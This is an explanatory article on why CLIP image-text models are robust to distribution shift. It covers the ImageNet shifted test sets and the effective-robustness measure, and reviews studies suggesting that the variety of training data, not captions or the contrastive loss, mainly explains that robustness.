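# Why CLIP and similar image-text models are robust to distribution shift: training data, loss function and language

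## What was unusual about CLIP's robustness, and how is it measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training a computer vision model on images and the text that accompanies them on the web. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, along with a family of trained models. The name refers to both the method, which other groups have since applied to their own data, and those first models, which are best called OpenAI's CLIP to avoid confusion.

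OpenAI's CLIP attracted attention for its robustness to distribution shift. Its accuracy fell far less than that of earlier image classifiers when the test images differed from those of the standard benchmark, for instance because they were sketches or showed objects from odd angles. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the training data, the training objective and the use of language, so it was unclear which change was responsible.

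### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes the task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image.

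Each training step starts with a batch of N image-text pairs. The encoders produce N image embeddings u and N text embeddings v, all scaled to length one. The similarity of image i and text j is then

sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / T

where the dot product measures how nearly the two embeddings point in the same direction, and T, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how much small differences in direction count. The batch gives an N-by-N table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. The contrastive loss is

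L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The second contains the probability of the right image for text i. Lowering L pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. A model that has learned nothing gives all 32,768 texts the same probability and has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. A perfect model's loss would approach zero.

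Most earlier image classifiers were trained with a cross-entropy loss. Their designers fixed a list of classes, people labelled each training image with one of them, and training raised the probability the model assigned to the correct label. Such a model can only predict classes from its list.

A CLIP model has no fixed list of classes, so the user supplies one at test time. To tell dogs from cats, the user gives the text encoder "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model chooses the one whose embedding is closer to that of the image. This is called zero-shot classification, and the words around the class name are called the prompt. The text embeddings take the place of the weights in an ordinary linear classifier. OpenAI used this method to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of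 the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

### ImageNet and the five shifted test sets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, many of them from the image-hosting site Flickr. The standard version comes from a 2012 competition and has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, with a separate set of 50,000 images for testing. A model's ImageNet accuracy is its score on those test images. Five other test sets reuse some or all of the same classes but contain different images.

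ImageNetV2 is the closest to the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recreated the test set as faithfully as they could. They collected 10,000 new images, using Flickr photographs from a similar period and giving crowdworkers the same labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, roughly what the field had gained in five years. The newest models lost the least, which is evidence against the suspicion that a decade of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not cope with even this small change.

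Two of the sets replace photographs with other depictions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), with 30,000 drawings, paintings and other non-photographic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The team gathered candidates with Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" and paid crowdworkers to pick out the real matches. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ImageNet's own annotators were given the opposite rule, "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), by Wang, Ge and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches that matches the ImageNet test set in classes and scale. A sketch keeps an object's outline but drops most of the colour and texture that convolutional networks tend to rely on.

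For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowdworkers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints, so that the images would not reflect photographers' usual choices. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Most objects are centred and unobstructed, which makes the images easy in some ways, but ImageNet models still did 40–45% worse on them.

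The last set, ImageNet-A, comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), also by Hendrycks and colleagues, who selected images that were difficult for one existing model. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how they collected unmodified photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, then classified them with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They deleted every image that the network classified correctly or misclassified with low confidence. They also removed by hand any pictures with several objects, which left 7,500 images in 200 classes.

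This filtering makes ImageNet-A awkward to use for comparisons. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at the ResNet-50. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For stronger models, each further point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Because a single straight line doesn't fit these results, later studies often leave ImageNet-A out of their figures or averages.

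All five are natural distribution shifts, because nobody altered the images to fool a model. Synthetic shifts add noise, blur or carefully computed pixel changes to existing test images.

### Why a simple drop in accuracy misleads

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking models by shifted accuracy alone therefore favours those that are better at recognising objects in general, even if they lose more accuracy under the shift.

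The size of the drop is also a poor way to rank models. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that the new accuracy of ordinary models was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. By that formula, a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet should lose 13.6 points and a model with 80% should lose 11.4. The second drop is smaller, but both are normal for models with those accuracies. A model that guesses at random would have no drop at all.

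Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on ImageNet and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted test set. The baseline trend β gives the shifted accuracy that is normal for a given ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of the model is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

An ordinary model lies on the trend, so its effective robustness is about zero. A model with ρ = 5 points is 5 points more accurate on the shifted images than an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If the shifted set covers only some of the 1,000 classes, acc₁ is the accuracy on ImageNet images of those classes, so that the two accuracies are comparable.

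To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, all trained on the 2012 ImageNet training set without any special technique for robustness, and fitted a line through their pairs of accuracies. They did not fit it to the raw percentages. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, but a straight line can, and one with a slope greater than one must: the ImageNetV2 formula above gives a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. They first stretched both axes with the logit function,

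logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which sends accuracies near 0 towards minus infinity and accuracies near 1 towards plus infinity. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 92%, since both multiply the odds of a correct answer by eleven. The baseline trend is then a straight line in the stretched coordinates,

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

with the slope a and the offset b estimated separately for each shifted test set. Converted back to percentages, it is a gentle curve that stays between 0 and 100%.

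Other work uses the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used it in *Accuracy on the Line* for 219 ImageNet models and found that a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in their ImageNetV2 accuracies. In companion experiments, mostly on smaller image collections, they changed the type of model, its settings, the length of training and the number of training examples from the same source. All of these changes moved models along the line rather than off it.

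The trend fits ImageNet models well on the shifts above, with an r² of 0.95 on ObjectNet, for instance, but it does not hold for every shift. On tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one, so a baseline trend would be of little use there. The choice of test set for acc₁ also matters, especially for models that never trained on ImageNet.

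A model with a high ρ can still be less accurate on shifted data than a standard model. In tests by Taori and colleagues, adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading pixel changes, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without it. They had lost so much accuracy overall that the trend predicted very low accuracy on those frames.

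By this measure, models had made almost no progress on natural shifts before CLIP. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used some technique meant to increase robustness. Many of those techniques worked against synthetic changes, but robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions on shifts like ImageNetV2 had trained on much more data than ImageNet, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5.

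### The 2021 results

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 (a deeper relative of the ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The two have the same ImageNet accuracy, so any difference on the other sets cannot come from one model being better at ImageNet. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
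|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The smallest gain, 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, is in some ways the most impressive. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-101 with exactly the same ImageNet accuracy and an effective robustness of 0.08 points on ImageNetV2, which puts it almost on the baseline trend. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore close to its 5.8-point lead, nearly three times the 2.1 points of the network trained on 11,000 classes.

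On ImageNet-Sketch, which keeps all 1,000 classes, the ResNet-101 loses 51 points and CLIP loses 16. CLIP scores higher on the renditions in ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R is still informative, because both models classified the same images into the same 200 classes.

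CLIP's 77.1% on ImageNet-A is a strong result, but its 74-point lead over ResNet-101 overstates the difference between the models, because much of the gap comes from how the dataset was built. ImageNet-A includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a Similar model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.2% against 76.1%). Ordinary models score close to zero on ImageNet-A up to about that accuracy and then improve sharply, so one a few points better on ImageNet would have scored far higher.

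OpenAI also averaged accuracy over seven natural shifts, the five above and two sets of video frames. Across its CLIP models, zero-shot use reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

### Five candidate causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, listed five differences between OpenAI's CLIP and a standard ImageNet classifier that might explain the results:

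- The size of the training set. OpenAI used 400 million image-text pairs, while the standard ImageNet training set has 1.2 million images.
- The training distribution, meaning the population of images and texts from which the examples come. OpenAI's pairs came from across the web, and ImageNet's images are photographs that people selected to fit 1,000 classes.
- Language supervision during training. A caption can mention the setting, the style or the other objects in a picture, and a class label names one thing.
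- Language at test time, in the form of prompts. CLIP classifies by comparing an image with sentences, and the wording of those sentences affects its accuracy.
- The contrastive loss, where ImageNet classifiers normally use cross-entropy.

Fang and colleagues did not count the network's design as a sixth candidate. The most accurate CLIP models use a vision transformer, a newer architecture than the ResNet, but OpenAI had trained CLIP models of several designs and sizes, and their robustness did not depend on either. OpenAI had stressed another difference, that a zero-shot model never trains on the benchmark's own images and so "can't 'cheat'" by learning patterns that hold only in ImageNet.

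Each of these explanations is plausible, and we can't tell from the published scores which are correct. Slides by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, list the two kinds of model in adjacent columns, which differ in every row. The 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 are the combined effect of all five changes, and would be the same if one change had produced the whole gain, if all five had contributed a little, or if two of them worked only in combination. Testing more models of the same two kinds would not tell us which of these happened. Other early image-text models such as ALIGN and BASIC were also very robust, but they too learned from web images and captions, so their results don't separate the effects of the changes.

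Older models with large training sets partly separate these factors, since they had neither captions nor a text encoder and some of them still gained robustness. But Taori and colleagues report a gain of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 for one network that used Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and a loss of 0.23 points for another that used the same collection. The two networks differ in architecture and training procedure, and both differ from ImageNet models in the amount and content of their data, so here too several explanations fit.

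Some of the possible explanations are also hard to separate. Nobody has sorted 400 million web images into consistent classes, and captions made it possible to train on such a varied collection. Language could therefore matter indirectly, by giving access to better data, even if captions themselves made the model no more robust than labels would. OpenAI kept its training set private, so outside researchers could not test this by retraining a conventional classifier on the same images.

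Researchers still had to train new models in matched sets on public data, changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Fang and colleagues did this for captions and labels, and their results suggested that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

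## Does training on captions make a model more robust than training on labels?

To test whether language supervision makes a model robust, researchers need a set of images with both captions and class labels. They can then train one model on the captions and another on the labels, and any difference in robustness can't come from the images. ImageNet had labels but no captions, and the public collections of captioned web images had no reliable labels, so Fang and colleagues recovered the text that people had originally posted with ImageNet's photographs.

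### ImageNet-Captions

The standard 2012 release of ImageNet does not record where each picture came from. A larger release from autumn 2011 includes a web address for each of its 14.2 million images, and many of those addresses point to Flickr. Flickr's API provides the title, description and tags for any photograph on the site.

Fang and colleagues kept the Flickr addresses for images in the 1,000 competition classes, which left 642,147 images covering every class except "teddy bear". They used duplicate-detection software to remove pictures that are not in the 2012 training set, and discarded about 14,000 more because of offensive text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of the standard training set. Each image has an ImageNet label and the text its owner gave it.

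The captions are untidy, like most text on the web. One photograph of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night", a rambling description of well over a hundred words, and tags such as "telephone" and "blackandwhite". About 90% of the captions are in English, and the median length is 17 words. The name of the ImageNet class appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the images, most often in the tags. This matters because the comparison with labels would be unfair if the captions rarely mentioned the object.

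Fang and colleagues joined each image's title, tags and description into one caption. A CLIP model trained on these captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.2% for one trained on titles alone.

### The comparison at equal accuracy

Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on captions, using the contrastive loss. For the label-trained model, they added an ordinary classification layer to the same image encoder and used cross-entropy. They also trained both kinds of model on smaller, class-balanced subsets of the images. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

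| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, interpolated | 31.5 | 25.3 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

With all the images, labels produced a much more accurate model than captions, so the first two rows don't tell us which kind of training is more robust. For that we need a label-trained model with an ImageNet accuracy of 31.5%. Fang and colleagues did not train one, but the models in the third and fourth rows lie on either side. The target of 31.5% is 49% of the way from 29.3% to 33.8%, and going the same fraction of the way between their ImageNetV2 scores gives

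23.1 + 0.49 × (27.6 − 23.1) ≈ 25.3

The last row applies this interpolation to each test set as a rough check on the published scores. Fang and colleagues did not do this calculation. They plotted all their models and compared the trends for the two kinds.

At equal ImageNet accuracy, the caption-trained model scores 1.3 points lower than the label-trained model on ImageNetV2, 1.0 lower on ImageNet-R and 1.4 lower on ImageNet-Sketch, but 2.2 points higher on ObjectNet. Averaged over the four sets, the caption-trained model scores 11.7% and the label-trained model scores 12.1%.

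Two of the trained models allow nearly the same comparison without interpolation. A model trained on 60% of the captions scored 23.0% on ImageNet, and one trained on 20% of the labels scored 22.8%. The caption-trained model was again slightly worse on the first three shifted sets and 2.2 points better on ObjectNet (6.6% against 4.4%). The small advantage on ObjectNet may therefore be real, but the caption-trained model had no similar advantage on the other sets. OpenAI's CLIP, by contrast, beat a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy on all of them.

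Fang and colleagues concluded that language supervision does not make a model more robust when the training images are the same. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) similarly reports that CLIP and DINO, a method that uses no captions or labels, produced comparably robust models when trained on 10 million web images. Captions may still help when some classes are rare in the training set. In an experiment that reused ImageNet-Captions, *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that more descriptive text made CLIP more robust to this imbalance, which is different from being robust to a change in the test images.

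### A better text encoder, and simpler captions

One possible objection is that 463,622 captions are too few to learn much about language. OpenAI trained CLIP on almost 900 times as many, and the text encoder might have learned something from them that makes the image encoder more robust.

Fang and colleagues tested this by starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP and training a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions. Using CLIP's text encoder raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 35.6% when that encoder could change during training, and to 38.3% when it was frozen. But accuracy on the four shifted sets rose only as much as the existing trend predicts. The frozen version averaged 15.6% on those sets, the same as the figure interpolated from label-trained models at 38.3% ImageNet accuracy.

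They also tried replacing the captions with a template such as "a photo of a payphone", which contains only the information in the label. This model still had a text encoder and a contrastive loss. It reached 50.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the label-trained model and 31.5% for the caption-trained one. Putting the template in front of the full caption gave only 34.7%, which suggests that most of the extra text hindered training for this task.

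The template-trained model was more accurate than the label-trained model on ImageNet but less accurate on every shifted set in the table. The largest gap was on ImageNet-R, where the template-trained model scored 17.4% and the label-trained model scored 21.5%. The contrastive loss and the text encoder therefore gave no robustness when the text contained only the class name, and real captions did not add any.

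### Limits of the experiment

All these models are much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. The best one trained on real captions reached 38.3% on ImageNet, while the CLIP model in OpenAI's comparison reached 76.2%. To apply the result to more accurate models, we have to assume that models trained on captions and models trained on labels keep following the same trend as accuracy rises.

Low accuracy also makes some differences hard to see, especially on ImageNet-Sketch. Training on captions gives 2.7% accuracy and training on labels gives 4.1%. The gap is only 1.4 points, but the odds of a correct answer are about a third lower with captions. The same difference in odds could produce a large gap between more accurate models. That gap would favour labels, so it doesn't support the idea that captions cause CLIP's robustness.

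A more serious limit of the experiment is that ImageNet was restricted to photographs, so even captions that describe a picture's style can teach a model little about sketches. Language might contribute more when the images are more varied. Fang and colleagues addressed this with another experiment on a broader Flickr collection, where a model that made very little use of language was about as robust as CLIP.

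The training settings also differed, with 32 passes through the data for the caption-trained models, 90 for the label-trained models, and different optimisers and batch sizes. These differences probably account for part of the gap in ImageNet accuracy. They are less likely to have hidden a large robustness effect, since Miller and colleagues found that such settings usually move models along the trend.

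### How language helps indirectly

Training on captions instead of labels did not make the models more robust when the images were the same. Fang and colleagues argue that captions still helped indirectly, by making varied web images usable without class labels. If so, a classifier trained on equally varied images with good labels should be about as robust as CLIP, but the labels would be very expensive.

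### Reading labels off captions

A cheap way to get such labels is to extract them from the captions. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) used a program that searches each caption for class names and related terms. It gives the image the matching label, or discards the image if nothing matches. A caption that mentions both an elephant and a zoo is ambiguous, and the program can either discard it or keep the first match. These labels can train an ordinary cross-entropy classifier with no text encoder.

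They applied this method to three public sources of captioned images. LAION is a very large collection of web images with the descriptions site owners gave them. Conceptual 12M is a smaller web collection that Google filtered for training caption-writing models. YFCC contains Flickr photos with their titles and descriptions. For each source, the table compares classifiers trained on the extracted labels with CLIP models trained on the same number of captioned images. The shifted score is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and all figures are percentages.

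| Source and number of images | Labels: ImageNet | Labels: shifted | Captions: ImageNet | Captions: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 2.6 million | 31.3 | 21.6 | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Conceptual 12M, 2.4 million | 21.1 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| YFCC, 3.9 million | 20.8 | 8.0 | 23.8 | 12.0 |

Neither method is better on all three sources. Captions do better on LAION at this size, but a classifier trained on 8 million LAION labels was more robust than a CLIP model with similar ImageNet accuracy. The classifier scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 28.6% under shift, while the CLIP model, trained on 13.7 million captioned images, scored 35.1% and 25.7%. On YFCC the classifiers were always less robust, even at similar ImageNet accuracy. A CLIP model with 20.2% on ImageNet averaged 9.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 8.0% for the label-trained model in the table.

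The source of the images makes a bigger difference than the choice between captions and labels. The models trained with labels on Conceptual 12M and YFCC have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the Conceptual 12M model is 9 points more accurate under distribution shift. This agrees with the main conclusion of Fang and colleagues, although the YFCC results are evidence that captions can help on some data.

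Errors in the extracted labels may explain some of that advantage. Feuer and colleagues tested the program on 100 ImageNet classes with known true labels and found that it was right for 89% of the images it labelled. Training on those labels instead of the true ones, with the same number of images, reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 71.4%. They suspect that the extracted labels are worse on YFCC than on LAION, whose creators filtered captions more strictly, but they could not check because neither collection has human labels.

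CLIP was much less sensitive to poor labelling. When Feuer and colleagues trained only on LAION or YFCC images that matched those 100 classes, the cross-entropy classifiers learned nothing useful, while the CLIP models reached 40.2% and 37.8%. This supports the view that captions matter because they let a model learn from images that nobody has properly labelled.

The rest of the caption also improved accuracy. When the researchers deleted every word that did not occur in the class names or prompts, a CLIP model's accuracy on the 100 classes fell from 57.4% to 47.6%. Its accuracy under shift fell in almost the same proportion, from 21.7% to 17.7%, so the extra words had little effect on how much of its accuracy the model kept under shift.

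### Matching CLIP on 100 classes

Feuer and colleagues also doubted that results from low-accuracy models apply to more accurate ones, arguing that trends can diverge at higher accuracy when the loss functions differ. They reduced the task to 100 classes so that they could compare accurate models without training on hundreds of millions of images.

Their follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), uses a training dataset called JANuS (Joint Annotations and Names Set). It has about 1.1 million images in four parts. One part has 100 classes from ImageNet-Captions, plus more than 50,000 Flickr photographs that the researchers checked by hand. Another comes from OpenImages, a public collection with human labels. The other two contain LAION and YFCC images whose captions mention one of the 100 classes.

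The main measure in this work is average accuracy under shift, not effective robustness. Feuer and colleagues avoided fitted trends because no single line fits models from many training sets. A plain average is easy to interpret but favours models that are more accurate in general. In the 2022 experiments on ImageNet images alone, for example, a label-trained model scored 33.3% under shift and a caption-trained model 21.7%. The label-trained model was also 23 points more accurate on ordinary test images, so its lead under shift doesn't show that it was more robust in Taori and colleagues' sense.

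Comparisons between models of similar ordinary accuracy are more informative. The table gives results for ResNet-50 classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and the 2022 paper's score for a CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data. All the models classified images into the same 100 classes.

| Training data and labels | Images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet part of JANuS, human labels | 0.12 million | 87.0 | 42.4 |
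| Standard ImageNet, human labels | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS, human and caption-derived labels | 1.1 million | 87.1 | 59.4 |
| JANuS, human labels and labels from an image classifier | 1.1 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS and more YFCC images, labels from CLIP | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| CLIP, captions | 400 million | 90.0 | 70.7 |

The classifier trained on 2.4 million images is as accurate under shift as the CLIP model, and slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Feuer and colleagues present this as the first time a standard architecture and loss have come close to CLIP's robustness with so little data. A model can therefore reach CLIP's accuracy on these shifts without a text encoder or contrastive loss of its own.

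However, this result is not fully independent of CLIP, because a large CLIP model from OpenAI generated labels for the 2.4 million images, so the classifier could learn from the judgements of a model that was already robust. A classifier trained with human labels where they existed and caption-derived labels elsewhere scored 59.4% under shift, about 11 points below CLIP. It still scored 9 points higher under shift than the standard ImageNet classifier, despite being 8 points less accurate on ordinary images. Both were trained with cross-entropy on nearly the same number of images, so the most likely reason is the greater variety of the JANuS images.

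Comparing 2.4 million images with 400 million also exaggerates how efficient the labels were. The researchers chose JANuS images that matched the test's 100 classes. OpenAI collected its data with no such test in mind, and most of its images must show other things. CLIP can also classify objects outside the 100 classes, but the JANuS classifier cannot. Two of the four shifted sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, contributed only 35 classes to the average.

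Feuer and colleagues compared these findings with the scores of more than 650 publicly available models. Among models trained on fewer than 400 million images, they found no reliable advantage for image-text training on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes or on a set of 100 dog breeds. Image-text models did have an advantage on the 100 mixed classes, perhaps because those classes are easier to tell apart by name. Above 400 million images, the evidence slightly favours image-text training, but the comparison included few conventional classifiers trained on that many images, and they also differed from the image-text models in architecture.

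### The effect of architecture

The survey also led Feuer and colleagues to dispute the idea that robustness depends almost entirely on data. They compared VGG-16, a 2014 convolutional network, with VOLO, a 2021 transformer-based design, both trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. VOLO scored about 15 points higher on ImageNetV2, 29 on ImageNet-R, 30 on ImageNet-Sketch and 51 on ImageNet-A.

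Part of this lead is what the baseline trend predicts for a more accurate model. The ImageNet-A figure is especially misleading, because VGG-16 is less accurate than the ResNet-50, where the trend bends. Feuer and colleagues still argue that VOLO's gains are larger than its ordinary accuracy would explain, and that several recent architectures do not follow the trend that Taori and colleagues found in 2020.

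Architecture can affect robustness, and the effect depends on the amount of training data. On the 1.1 million JANuS images, a small vision transformer averaged 46.4% accuracy under shift, while a ResNet-50, an older design of similar size, averaged 65.6%. Among the public models, many of which had far more training data, vision transformers took 60 of the top 100 places for accuracy under shift on the full 1,000 classes. Architecture doesn't explain the results for captions and labels, because both research groups used a ResNet-50 image encoder for the caption-trained and label-trained models in their controlled comparisons.

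## Does the contrastive loss make a model robust?

The contrastive loss might be sufficient for robustness, so that a model trained with it is robust whatever images it learns from. Or it might be necessary, so that varied web images produce a robust model only when the model is trained with this loss. Sufficiency is easier to test, because researchers can train a model on ImageNet with a contrastive loss and compare it with an ordinary classifier. To test necessity, they have to train on web images without a contrastive loss.

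### Contrastive training on ImageNet

Contrastive training can use images alone. The SimCLR method, for example, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours. Training pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes them away from those of other pictures in the batch. The loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's, with a second copy of the picture in place of the caption. The resulting encoder doesn't predict classes, so researchers train a classifier on top of it with labelled images.

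Fang and colleagues tested several models that had learned from ImageNet in this way or a similar one, and all had little or no effective robustness. The models included SimCLRv2, an improved SimCLR; MoCo, which compares each picture with a stored set of others; SwAV, which sorts pictures into clusters; and SimSiam, which pulls the two copies together without pushing other pictures away.

The most robust of these ImageNet models was MAE (masked autoencoder), which has no contrastive loss. Its training hides parts of an image and teaches the network to fill them in. MAE was slightly more robust than the contrastive models but much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave open why it did better than the contrastive models. Architecture may have contributed, since MAE uses vision transformers and several of the other methods used ResNets.

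These methods compare images with images. CLIP's loss compares images with text, but it did not make models more robust on ImageNet-Captions either. Those models were not very accurate, but Fang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on the whole ImageNet training set, using a template with the class name as each image's caption. It reached 76.6% on ImageNet, slightly above the 76.2% of the CLIP model in OpenAI's comparison, but was only about as robust as an ordinary classifier. Feuer and colleagues found the same when they repeated the comparison on 100 classes. A contrastive loss is therefore not sufficient for robustness, even when it compares images with text and the model is accurate.

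### SimCLR and classification on Flickr images

The loss might still be necessary. Fang and colleagues came close to testing this with YFCC-15M, a set of 14,829,396 Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set are more robust than ImageNet models. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could be equally robust with almost no use of language, and trained one in three steps:

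1. They started from a vision transformer that another group had trained with SimCLR on the YFCC-15M images, without the text.
2. They extracted labels by searching the text for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. They kept only images whose text named exactly one class, which left 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of the set.
3. They trained the network on these labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy, updating the encoder as well as the new classification layer.

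The finished model has no text encoder and was never trained to compare images with captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model with the same image architecture, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

The two YFCC models are also about equally far above the ImageNet trend. By interpolation, the label-trained ImageNet-Captions models would average about 14.3% across four shifted test sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet) at an ImageNet accuracy of 35.7%, and about 15.4% at 37.9%. If the YFCC averages cover the same four sets, both YFCC models have an effective robustness of about 4.5 points.

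The labels were poor, so Fang and colleagues had to adjust how they trained the model. One class had 280,351 images, about a sixth of the total, while another had a single image and 47 classes had none. When they drew training images at random, an early version reached only 15.0% on ImageNet. Drawing equally from each class raised this to 32.1%. Training for five passes through the data lowered accuracy to 27.1%, so they stopped after one. Synonyms and stronger image alterations accounted for the remaining improvement.

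This experiment is good evidence that a model can be as robust as CLIP without a language model. It is weaker evidence about the contrastive loss, because SimCLR also uses one. The experiment also did not remove language completely, since the labels came from captions.

A model trained only on the labelled images, without SimCLR, would have been a cleaner test. Fang and colleagues tried this, but the model reached only 3.6% accuracy on ImageNet after one pass through the data and 5.7% after twenty, which was too low for a useful comparison. It was trained on about a ninth as many images as CLIP.

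The more accurate cross-entropy classifiers that Feuer and colleagues later trained from scratch on YFCC were less robust than CLIP models of similar accuracy, so SimCLR may have helped make Fang and colleagues' model robust. The contrastive loss could be the reason, but SimCLR also let the model learn from the 13 million images without a usable label. Training on all the YFCC images with a non-contrastive method such as MAE, followed by the same classification step, would help separate these explanations.

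### Cross-entropy on other web images

In the 2022 experiments by Feuer and colleagues, cross-entropy classifiers did better when trained on data sources other than YFCC, but neither loss consistently gave higher scores on individual test sets. With 2.6 million LAION images, the cross-entropy classifier scored 25.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and CLIP scored 21.7%, but on ImageNet-R the classifier scored 29.9% and CLIP scored 39.8%. With 2.4 million images from Conceptual 12M, the classifier was ahead on ImageNet-R, by 32.4% to 29.3%, and almost level with CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch.

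ImageNet-A was an exception. Feuer and colleagues report that cross-entropy models did worse than CLIP models on it whatever the training data. For example, when trained on LAION, they scored 3.9% and CLIP models scored 7.2%. We can learn little about more accurate models from such low scores, and among public models the gap nearly disappeared at very high ImageNet accuracy.

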